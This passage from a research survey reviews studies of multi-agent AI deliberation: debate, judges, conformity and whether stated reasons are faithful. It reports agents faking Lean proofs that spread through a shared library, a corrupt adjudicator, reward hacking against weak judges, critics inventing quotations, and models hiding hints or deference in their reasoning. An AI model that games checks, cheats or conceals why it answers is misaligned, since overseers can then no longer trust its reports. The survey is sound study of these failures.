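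A fairer comparison holds the number of referrals fixed. If the system answers 80% of the questions and refers the rest, its error rate is 10.2% when it ranks answers by the first votes and 15.5% when it ranks them by the second. With no referrals, the error rate would be 16.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 50% means that agreement is no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models and two sets of questions, AUROC fell from 62–69% before consultation to 54–57% after.

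On the US questions, the final answer was right 81–94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time when they had begun with a two-to-one split and then become unanimous. Both kinds of group are unanimous in the second vote, so that vote alone can't distinguish them.

This is because a lone dissenter gave way to the majority almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. When it alone had the right answer, it adopted the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases. When it was wrong, it joined the majority in 63–78% of cases.

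Nguyen and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if only the mistaken dissenters had given way, with the groups becoming unanimous just as often. AUROC stayed at 61–68%, close to its original level. So agreement after discussion can still be informative, provided that the agents who switch are mostly those who were wrong. People solving the logic puzzles behaved roughly this way, but the real agents in this experiment read a summary of one another's reasons and mostly chose the most common answer.

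The summary was short and included only the opening of each analysis, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. When copies of Qwen3-32B read one another's full analyses of the Vietnamese questions, correct dissenters still gave in about two-thirds of the time, and AUROC after consultation was 55%. A group of three different models also lost much of its signal. The experiment had no answer-only condition, so it can't show whether sharing reasons did more harm than sharing answers alone would have. The researchers also switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, and models that reason at length might give in less often.

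A simple remedy is to save the votes from before the consultation and use them to decide what to refer. If the first three votes agree, the system can skip the consultation. This kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full procedure and cut the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7, depending on the model and questions. Even a record of whether any agent changed its vote was a better warning than the final agreement. Designers can still require justifications, as long as agents commit to an answer before reading anyone else's reasons.

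### Hiding the answers doesn't keep agents independent

If agents go by how many others gave each answer, one option is to hide the answers and share only the reasoning. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* with groups of 25 agents. Each group consisted of copies of a single small model, one of three with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each agent had a role and an initial opinion on a contested topic, with opinions balanced so that neither side started ahead. In every round, each agent wrote its position, confidence and reasoning, but its neighbors saw only the reasoning. A separate model then rated the opinion expressed in each text from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

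Fadel and colleagues measured diversity by the variance of those ratings, which is 1 if half the agents are at each extreme and 0 if they all agree. They compared each group with a solo run in which the same agents reread only their own previous text. After ten rounds, the groups were less diverse than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side. The groups also ended up more extreme, so they hadn't settled on a compromise.

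The solo agents lost 44% of their variance on average without reading anyone else's views, so part of the drift comes from the model itself. The 108 comparisons use each of the 36 solo runs three times, so they provide less independent evidence than 108 comparisons with separate solo runs would. Still, the difference between group and solo runs is very consistent.

These topics have no right answer, so convergence isn't an error in itself, but it is a problem for a designer who counts 25 agents as 25 independent checks. Agents still converged when their answers were hidden, presumably because a paragraph arguing for a policy reveals the writer's position anyway. They also converged under three changes to the procedure, one of which told agents to reason from their own role and not to cite agreement as a reason. Each change preserved more variance than ordinary discussion in 65 to 84 of 108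 runs, compared with about 54 expected by chance, but the changes mostly delayed the collapse in variance by about one round.

### When the checker fails or cheats

A formal proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it, though it should still be the safest kind of justification because no agent has to be persuaded. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which agents had to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One agent found a way to get fraudulent proofs accepted. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, and the cheating spread when other agents searched the library for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

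Agents could report cheating to an adjudicator, but then the group depends on the adjudicator's honesty. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which a central host ruled on complaints. When the host's own organization cheated, the host upheld none of the 42 complaints against the organization's agents and all 55 of the organization's false reports against innocent agents. It also let through 71 of the organization's crimes. The other agents could have proposed removing the organization's members, but none did. Offenders in the simulations also later targeted the agents that had reported them, which gives an honest agent a reason to stay quiet. All the agents ran on a single model, and results varied widely between runs with identical rules, so the counts are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

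A jury of randomly chosen agents would avoid giving one host all the power, but the arithmetic of the jury theorem applies here too, so a jury works only while most agents are honest. If a coalition whose members always vote together controls 60% of a large population, honest agents have a majority on 32% of five-member juries and only 27% of nine-member ones. Requiring jurors to give reasons wouldn't change those votes, though it would give someone outside the coalition a record to check.

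## Experiments in which an arbiter reads the arguments

An agent that debates its peers already has an answer when it reads their reasons. It may keep that answer because it came up with it, or drop it because most of the group disagrees. An arbiter has no earlier answer to defend and no group to agree with, and a designer can give it tools and instructions for checking particular claims. But because an arbiter decides alone, a single justification, whether sound or misleading, can persuade it to overrule a majority of any size.

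An arbiter, which researchers usually call the judge, might choose the right answer without reading any arguments, so researchers compare its decisions after a debate with its decisions under two simpler conditions. In direct answering, the judge sees only the question. In consultancy, the judge reads only one side, which argues for an answer that may be wrong. If judges do better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opposing side probably told them something useful.

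### Debaters that can read what the judge cannot

Irving and colleagues first tried their debate game on images. The debaters revealed information to a judge with a limited view, and this helped the judge classify the images more accurately. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about a passage of text that the judge couldn't read, and debate helped both human and AI judges. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding evidence, as agents do when they share facts that only one of them has.

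Debate can help judges more when the debaters are trained. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters practiced against copies of themselves.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as debaters and weaker models as judges. On mathematics, coding and logic problems, where no text was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than on tasks with hidden text, and it didn't consistently beat direct answering. Designers should therefore expect less benefit from the agents' arguments when the arbiter can read everything the agents have read.

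### A critic for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when arguments help a judge that has all the information. In their version of debate, a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic running on the same model reads the answer and states whether it agrees. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. Because the critic may agree with the proposer, it is more like a second checker than an opponent. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

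The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but detects no errors. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. Each F1 score is twice the number of answers the judge correctly puts in that category, divided by the number it puts there plus the number that belong there. The judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 140/170 = 82% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%. A judge that catches 15 of the 30 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 73%.

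The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts where the judge had checked the answer for itself, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
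| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

These models date from 2025 and 2026. The critic clearly helped in three pairings, and the small changes in the other two could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Reading arguments from only one side had made judges more willing to accept any answer. A critic could give them a specific reason for doubt, such as an input on which a program would fail.

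Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for success. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must verify what the critic tells it instead of just summarizing it. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critique to read. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

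Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of a difference in overall ability. But a designer can measure both conditions before using a critic, so the proposal is useful even as a hypothesis.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. If the designer trusts the critic, using its verdict directly would therefore work about as well as having a judge read its arguments. A judge is more useful when the critic might be dishonest, which these experiments didn't test. The main comparisons also don't separate the effect of the critic's reasons from the effect of knowing that it disagrees.

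Argument beyond the opening positions made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges that read only the opening positions reached the same verdict as judges that read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. For a single decision, a designer could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals.

### Training models to persuade a judge

A rebuttal may be more useful when the judge is weak and its verdicts serve as training rewards. A model rewarded for a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving problems, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems, a solver of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

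Without a critic, the solver learned tricks such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. The judge approved more of its solutions even as fewer were right. Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. With the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. More importantly, it stayed near its peak.

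Letting the solver reply to the critic did not help in preliminary tests with the normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. Elasky and colleagues' result may therefore not extend to training, or to judges that can do little checking themselves.

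The critics also learned to exploit the judge. Their reward depended on convincing it that the solution was wrong, and they learned to quibble with correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them. In early tests without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solutions.

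In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but the critic improved only slowly. A critic that just had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. An agent can therefore identify a wrong answer without being able to write a justification that persuades the judge.

An argument can also be wrong but too tangled for anyone to refute. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes this problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes raised in 2020. A dishonest debater splits its claim into many smaller ones and hides the flaw in one that is extremely hard to check. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this. A prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the claim whose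 probability it thinks is most mistaken, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to check. The estimator only has to give well-calibrated probabilities, not find the flaw. The theory assumes that small changes in these probabilities don't greatly affect the main claim, which rules out an argument that fails if any one of a hundred uncertain steps is wrong. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play the two roles, but neither role improved reliably. They don't consider this a refutation of prover-estimator debate, and they didn't measure obfuscation.

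### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on claims about ten scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (released in 2025), and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

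Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where one model argued for either the true or the false claim and answered the judge's questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two conditions could easily be due to chance.

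Judges were more accurate when they were confident. In a larger sample that included people from the group experiments, judges were right 61% of the time overall after reading a debate, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

AI judges with no assigned beliefs started out much more accurate than the human judges:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
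| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small Google model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges were probably trained on the relevant facts, so the debaters gave them little new information.

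For a closer comparison with the human judges, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to adopt a true or a false general belief. Accuracy started near 50%. It rose from 50.3% to 60.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% with GPT-4o, while the other three large models barely changed. The paper's title is too sweeping, since two AI judges did improve. But a model told to hold a false belief differs from a person who really holds one. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results partly depend on how each model balanced the two instructions.

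### Panels of judges

In a study by Carro and colleagues, voting added little to human judges' accuracy after a debate, and discussion did not improve it. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time. In nearly the same sample, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. People in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it.

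For the AI panels, the researchers gave some judges a true belief and others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When no consensus was required, discussion raised the accuracy of judges on seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of judges on panels of seven Sonnet copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

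The difference came partly from how judges in the minority behaved. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This supports using different models if the judges talk to each other, but the mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole effect. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven brought no significant gain.

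### Judging the step where the reasoning splits

An arbiter can also work with answers and reasoning that agents have already produced. This is attractive when the group gets the answer wrong but at least one agent has it right, because the arbiter only has to recognize the right answer. Yang, Li and colleagues built a system called AgentAuditor to do this (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026).

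AgentAuditor cuts each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings to form a tree, in which agents share a path until their reasoning diverges. At each fork, the arbiter sees the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, chooses the branch with better support, and moves to the next fork. In the earlier sum, 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12, agents A and C both calculate 23 × 6 = 138, but A then writes 24 − 24 = 0 and C writes 24 × 12 = 288. An arbiter that sees only this fork can concentrate on the order of operations without reading three complete solutions.

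Yang and colleagues compared AgentAuditor with a majority vote and an ordinary AI judge that reads all the reasoning. They used small Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Majority vote | Ordinary AI judge | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, four benchmarks and four group designs | 56.3% | 55.8% | 59.5% |
| GSM8K accuracy when the majority was right | 100% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
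| GSM8K accuracy when only a minority was right | 0% | 6.7% | 65.4% |
| Tokens used by the arbiter per question | – | 1,762 | 973 |

AgentAuditor beat majority vote by about three points, while the ordinary judge did no better than the vote. On GSM8K, the ordinary judge rarely chose a correct minority answer and sometimes overturned a correct majority. The two GSM8K rows probably cover only selected questions, because if the ordinary judge had overturned a tenth of the correct majorities across the whole benchmark, it would have scored much further below the vote than it did.

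The comparison doesn't show that looking only at the forks caused the gain. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the arbiter on examples where the number of supporters didn't reliably indicate the right branch, and an ordinary judge with similar training might have improved too. AgentAuditor can also keep several branches open and, if their answers differ, solve the problem again itself. The advantage was smaller with better models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.4 to 0.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which left fewer errors to correct.

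### Arbitration over drawings of molecules

Chauvin and Jager (2026), in *Debate, Not Voting*, found a larger gain on a practical task: converting chemists' published drawings of molecules into text codes that computers can use. Three specialist programs read 1,000 drawings from real documents, and each got between 42.4% and 46.0% exactly right. At least one program was right on 60.8% of the drawings, but choosing the most common answer gave the right code for only 52.7%.

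Chauvin and Jager had four AI agents examine the programs' answers. One described the drawing, another used chemistry software to compare the answers with that description, a third could propose a correction, and a supervisor made the final decision. The system redrew each proposed correction and rejected it if the new drawing didn't match the original. Accuracy was 59.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role and 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.8, both 2026 models. These accuracies were 7.0 and 9.2 points higher than the vote's.

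Opus found the right structure for 76 molecules that all three programs had misread, but it got 65 wrong that at least one program had read correctly. It did worse on molecules whose three-dimensional arrangement mattered. It got 44.5% of those right, while at least one program was right for 49.0% of them.

The study is good evidence that arbitration with checks can beat voting, but it doesn't show that argument produced the gain. The specialist programs gave answers without reasons, and the agents gathered evidence by examining the drawings themselves. Chauvin and Jager didn't test the system without its chemistry software or redrawing check, or test how well Opus could read the drawings alone. Opus may have read many of them unaided, since removing any one of the three programs lowered accuracy by no more than 1.3 points in a test on 300 molecules.

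Those checks may have been important. Agents proposed corrections for 423 molecules with Opus and 120 with Sonnet, but the final answer differed from the starting candidate in similar numbers of cases, 278 with Opus and 253 with Sonnet. The system's checks rejected most of the extra proposals. Its errors were still hard to notice. With Opus, 999 of the 1,000 final answers described valid chemical structures, although 381 were wrong, and the system couldn't decline to answer.

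### When a judge sees what other agents think

A judge can rate the same answer differently when it is shown the discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had AI judges rate answers from 1 to 5, with and without six short claims attributed to other people. The claims were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the visible claims shifted judges' ratings in opposite directions. Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when the claims were correct and lower when they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse, perhaps because an answer looks worse beside a correct claim and better beside a false one. The claims had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B's ratings for these questions. Adjusting every judge's ratings in the same way therefore can't correct for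 the bias.

The claims in this experiment were scripted and contained no arguments, so a real debate might affect judges differently. Even without peer claims, the judges had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The four downloadable judges gave known-right answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 and known-wrong answers 2.3, compared with 4.9 and 1.6 when they could see the correct answer. Guerra and colleagues suggest having a judge rate each answer before it sees the discussion and then report whether the discussion changes its rating. A designer could do the same with an arbiter, using questions with known answers to test whether the changes are usually improvements.

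## Tests of whether a stated reason is the real one

An arbiter can check whether "24 × 12 = 288" is right without learning whether the agent used that step to reach its answer. The agent may have copied the answer from a peer and written the working afterward. Anyone who reads justifications to learn how a group made its decision relies on their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what produced the answer.

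A justification can be faithful but wrong, or unfaithful but correct. In the sum 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12, agent A writes 24 − 24 = 0, which is presumably why it answers 142. Suppose a note in agent C's prompt gives the answer as −122, and C adopts it, then writes out both products without mentioning the note. C's working is correct, though it isn't why C gave that answer. An arbiter can still check the working, and agent A can use it to find its own mistake.

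A justification can also be persuasive without giving the real reason for a decision. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that break safety rules when under pressure to finish a task. Their explanations stay fluent and plausible but contain less information about what determined their decisions.

### Planting a hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that many researchers still use. They asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the order of the options. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. Models often followed the hints without mentioning them.

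*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table covers five kinds of hint, each with 5,976 attempts.

| Hint | Switched to the hinted answer | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
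| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The two lowest rates in the table are for the hints that most resemble what an agent reads in a debate: its own earlier answer and an expert's opinion.

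The exact rates are uncertain. Some models would have switched to the hinted answer by chance, so they had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Models switched 186 times with a sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list. If about that many switches happen by chance, they could account for over a quarter of the cases in the first row. Excluding them would raise that row's rate to about 50%, still the lowest. The definition of acknowledgment matters even more. When Young used a method that counted almost any mention of the hint, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Most models mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

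Reasoning models usually write private reasoning before the reply that others see. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning and 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so a short reply might omit the hint along with the rest of the reasoning. The gap still matters for groups because peers normally read only the reply.

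*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared models' private reasoning about moral verdicts with the justifications they gave users. The justifications didn't always use the same arguments as the reasoning, and they were harder to defend against criticism. That may be partly because models could see both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending the justification. Nobody outside the developer can make this comparison for some models, such as GPT-5.4, which returns its reasoning in encrypted form.

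*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. When Gemma-3-4B generated 16 explanations per case, at least one mentioned a professor's hint in close to 90% of cases. But the figure was below 50% for two other models, and an agent in a debate normally gives its peers only one explanation.

Models can also leave out some kinds of hints more often than others. Young cites 2025 work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. In a group, an agent that behaved like this would rarely credit a peer for a correct answer, so its agreement would look like independent confirmation.

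### Cutting or altering the reasoning

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or rewording it, and then checking whether the answer changed. For example, an experimenter could stop agent C after "23 × 6 = 138" and make it answer. If it still answers −122, it didn't need to write the remaining steps. The experimenter could also change 288 to 298. An agent that follows its written working should then answer −132.

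The answer's dependence on the reasoning varied widely from task to task and was often weaker in larger models. Later results disagree about the effect of model size. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) concludes that larger models follow their written steps more. It also cites a 2026 study of 13 models by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, in which inserting errors into mathematical reasoning reduced accuracy much less in larger models than in smaller ones.

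These results are hard to compare because an unchanged answer isn't always a sign of unfaithfulness. An agent that still answers −122 after reading 298 may have ignored its working, which would be unfaithful, or it may have noticed the error and fixed it. Cutting the working has a similar problem, since it also removes information the agent could have used. *CRoS* (2026) found that models trained to do well on these tests learned to exploit them. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a cut wrote shorter, less informative reasoning, and models rewarded for reacting to inserted mistakes corrected themselves less. Designers can use these tests to measure agents, but rewarding agents for passing them could make their justifications worse.

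Written reasoning seems to influence a model's answer most when the model can't do the task without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links this influence to task difficulty, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), users pressured models that reason about images into wrong answers. On a task that required a lot of reasoning, most of the wrong answers disappeared when the experimenters restored the reasoning each model had written without pressure, which shows that the answers on that task depended on the written reasoning.

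Much of a model's reasoning may have little effect on its answer, even when some of it does. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models reach a point after which further steps rarely change the answer much. That point can come very early after a debate message. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that small models had often settled on a new answer before writing anything.

### Agreeing for different reasons

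All these tests examine one agent at a time. Agents in a group can also agree on an answer but give reasons that can't all be true. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with three agents that recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One correctly says that atropine blocks the receptors through which a nerve slows the heart. Another says it stimulates a different receptor, and the third says it blocks an enzyme. A vote would record unanimous support for the right drug, even though two of the three explanations are wrong.

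Incompatible reasons for the same recommendation suggest that the agents remembered the recommendation and made up explanations for it. They don't prove that any stated reason is unfaithful, because each agent may have relied on the reason it wrote. Agents that answer from memory could all be wrong about a case where the mechanism matters, such as a patient for whom the usual drug won't work.

To see how common this is, Wang and Yang ran one-round debates among three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, on about 1,000 medical questions. They matched each step of one agent's reasoning with the most similar step from an agent that gave the same answer. On the more open-ended set of questions, debate reduced contradictions from 14.4% to 5.4% of the matched steps, but the steps became slightly less similar in meaning (from 0.801 to 0.769, where 1 is identical). The debating agents' reasoning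 also covered a smaller share of the points in experts' explanations than the reasoning of agents that voted independently, by 8.6 percentage points. The fall in contradictions is unreliable because the analysis had to exclude the 14% of questions on which debate left no majority answer.

Contradictory reasons like those in the atropine example were rare. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning on each of two sets of questions:

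| What the agents' reasoning looked like | Multiple-choice exam | More open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Different but compatible arguments | 23 | 18 |
| At least one agent adopted the answer with no reasoning | 11 | 15 |
| Contradictory premises | 2 | 1 |
| Other differences, such as level of detail | 14 | 16 |

The researchers found 12 and 15 contradictions when they made agents name the fact behind every claim, so some may have gone unnoticed in loose prose. Wang and Yang class different but compatible arguments as a severe failure, which seems wrong. If one doctor diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and another from a blood test, their agreement is stronger evidence because their reasons differ. The agents that gave no reasoning are more worrying. A justification requirement would catch them, though they might then invent a reason.

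### Reasons that hide deference

An agent that defers to someone could say so, which would tell readers not to count its vote as independent, but few agents do. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) examined agents that had cheated on programming tasks. Among those that had read a peer's message about cheating, 13.7% defended cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4% of those whose peer was silent. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites." Almost as many agents cheated when the peer was silent (264, compared with 278), so many of the other 86% would probably have cheated anyway and weren't necessarily hiding a peer's influence.

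Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deference more directly in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*. They recorded each model's answer to a question, then asked again, adding that a Stanford professor suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to the professor's wrong one.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
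| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning before answering reduced deference in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much as it reduced conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. But when the three small downloadable models in the table (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) still deferred, their reasoning often hid it. On questions with a right answer, the reasoning usually supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the professor's at the end. Less often, it contained a false calculation or an invented fact. On questions of opinion, it listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out the drawbacks.

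Feng and colleagues interpret these flaws as rationalization, but some may be ordinary mistakes that happened to lead to the professor's answer, since the analysis selected responses that gave that answer. A reader couldn't have spotted deference from the style, because the length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone of the reasoning hardly changed when a suggestion was present. Failure to mention the suggestion isn't a reliable sign of deference either, because models that resisted the suggestion usually didn't mention it.

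The models in this study date from 2022 to 2025 and deferred to a professor or a user, not to other agents. Newer models seem to defer mainly when they can't check the answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to pressure on 1 of 80 problems it could solve and 13 of 24 it couldn't. In nearly 1,200 conversations where Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned for as long as they were allowed, neither adopted a wrong answer that a user pushed. On opinion questions, more reasoning had mixed effects.

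Agents can also hide disagreement from one another. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents private opinions and had them join a group conversation. Across eight models, agents that privately disagreed with the apparent consensus went along with it 52–92% of the time, even without instructions to fit in. 80% of the agents opposed the apparent consensus, but when asked privately, they underestimated that share by 14 to 38 percentage points. Reading only the conversation would have misled an outsider too.

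### Disagreement on request

Conversely, agents can voice disagreement that has little to do with their answers. In Qian's debates on opinion questions, instructions on tone strongly affected agents' ratings of how much they agreed but hardly affected their answers, which were the same at the end as at the start in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. The instructions changed the replies as well as the ratings, since a separate model that read the replies without seeing the ratings mostly confirmed the ratings.

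Qian then privately told one agent in a pair to oppose whatever its peer had just written. All 300 replies expressed disagreement, although 52% of replies at the same points had expressed strong agreement without this instruction. The peers then changed their answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Because an agent can write an objection on request that it wouldn't otherwise have raised, an objection in a transcript is weak evidence that the agent had doubts.

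Stated agreement was more informative when an agent conceded a point. Agents that strongly agreed with a peer's objection to their view changed their answer every time in committees of only GPT-5.6 models, and 55% of the time in committees that also included Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each type of committee had only 16 to 20 such cases.

In other cases, an agent agreed less with its stated reasons but kept its answer. After a peer's objection, Qwen3.8-27B usually went from "completely" to "mostly" agreeing with its own earlier statement, while remaining almost certain to choose the same option. Perhaps its answer didn't rest on the reasons it gave up, or perhaps enough good ones remained. The questions had no right answer, so keeping an opinion wasn't a mistake. The same models might change their answers more readily if a peer could point to an error in a calculation.

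### Whether the origin of a reason matters

These results could support the objection that agents asked to justify a decision just supply a reason after deciding on other grounds. The objection is strongest when people use the reasons to predict what an agent will do next. Suppose a payment agent logs that it paid an invoice because the goods had arrived. The company will expect it to refuse payment when goods are missing. But if the goods had arrived and the agent actually paid because a peer had approved the invoice, it may also pay when goods are missing.

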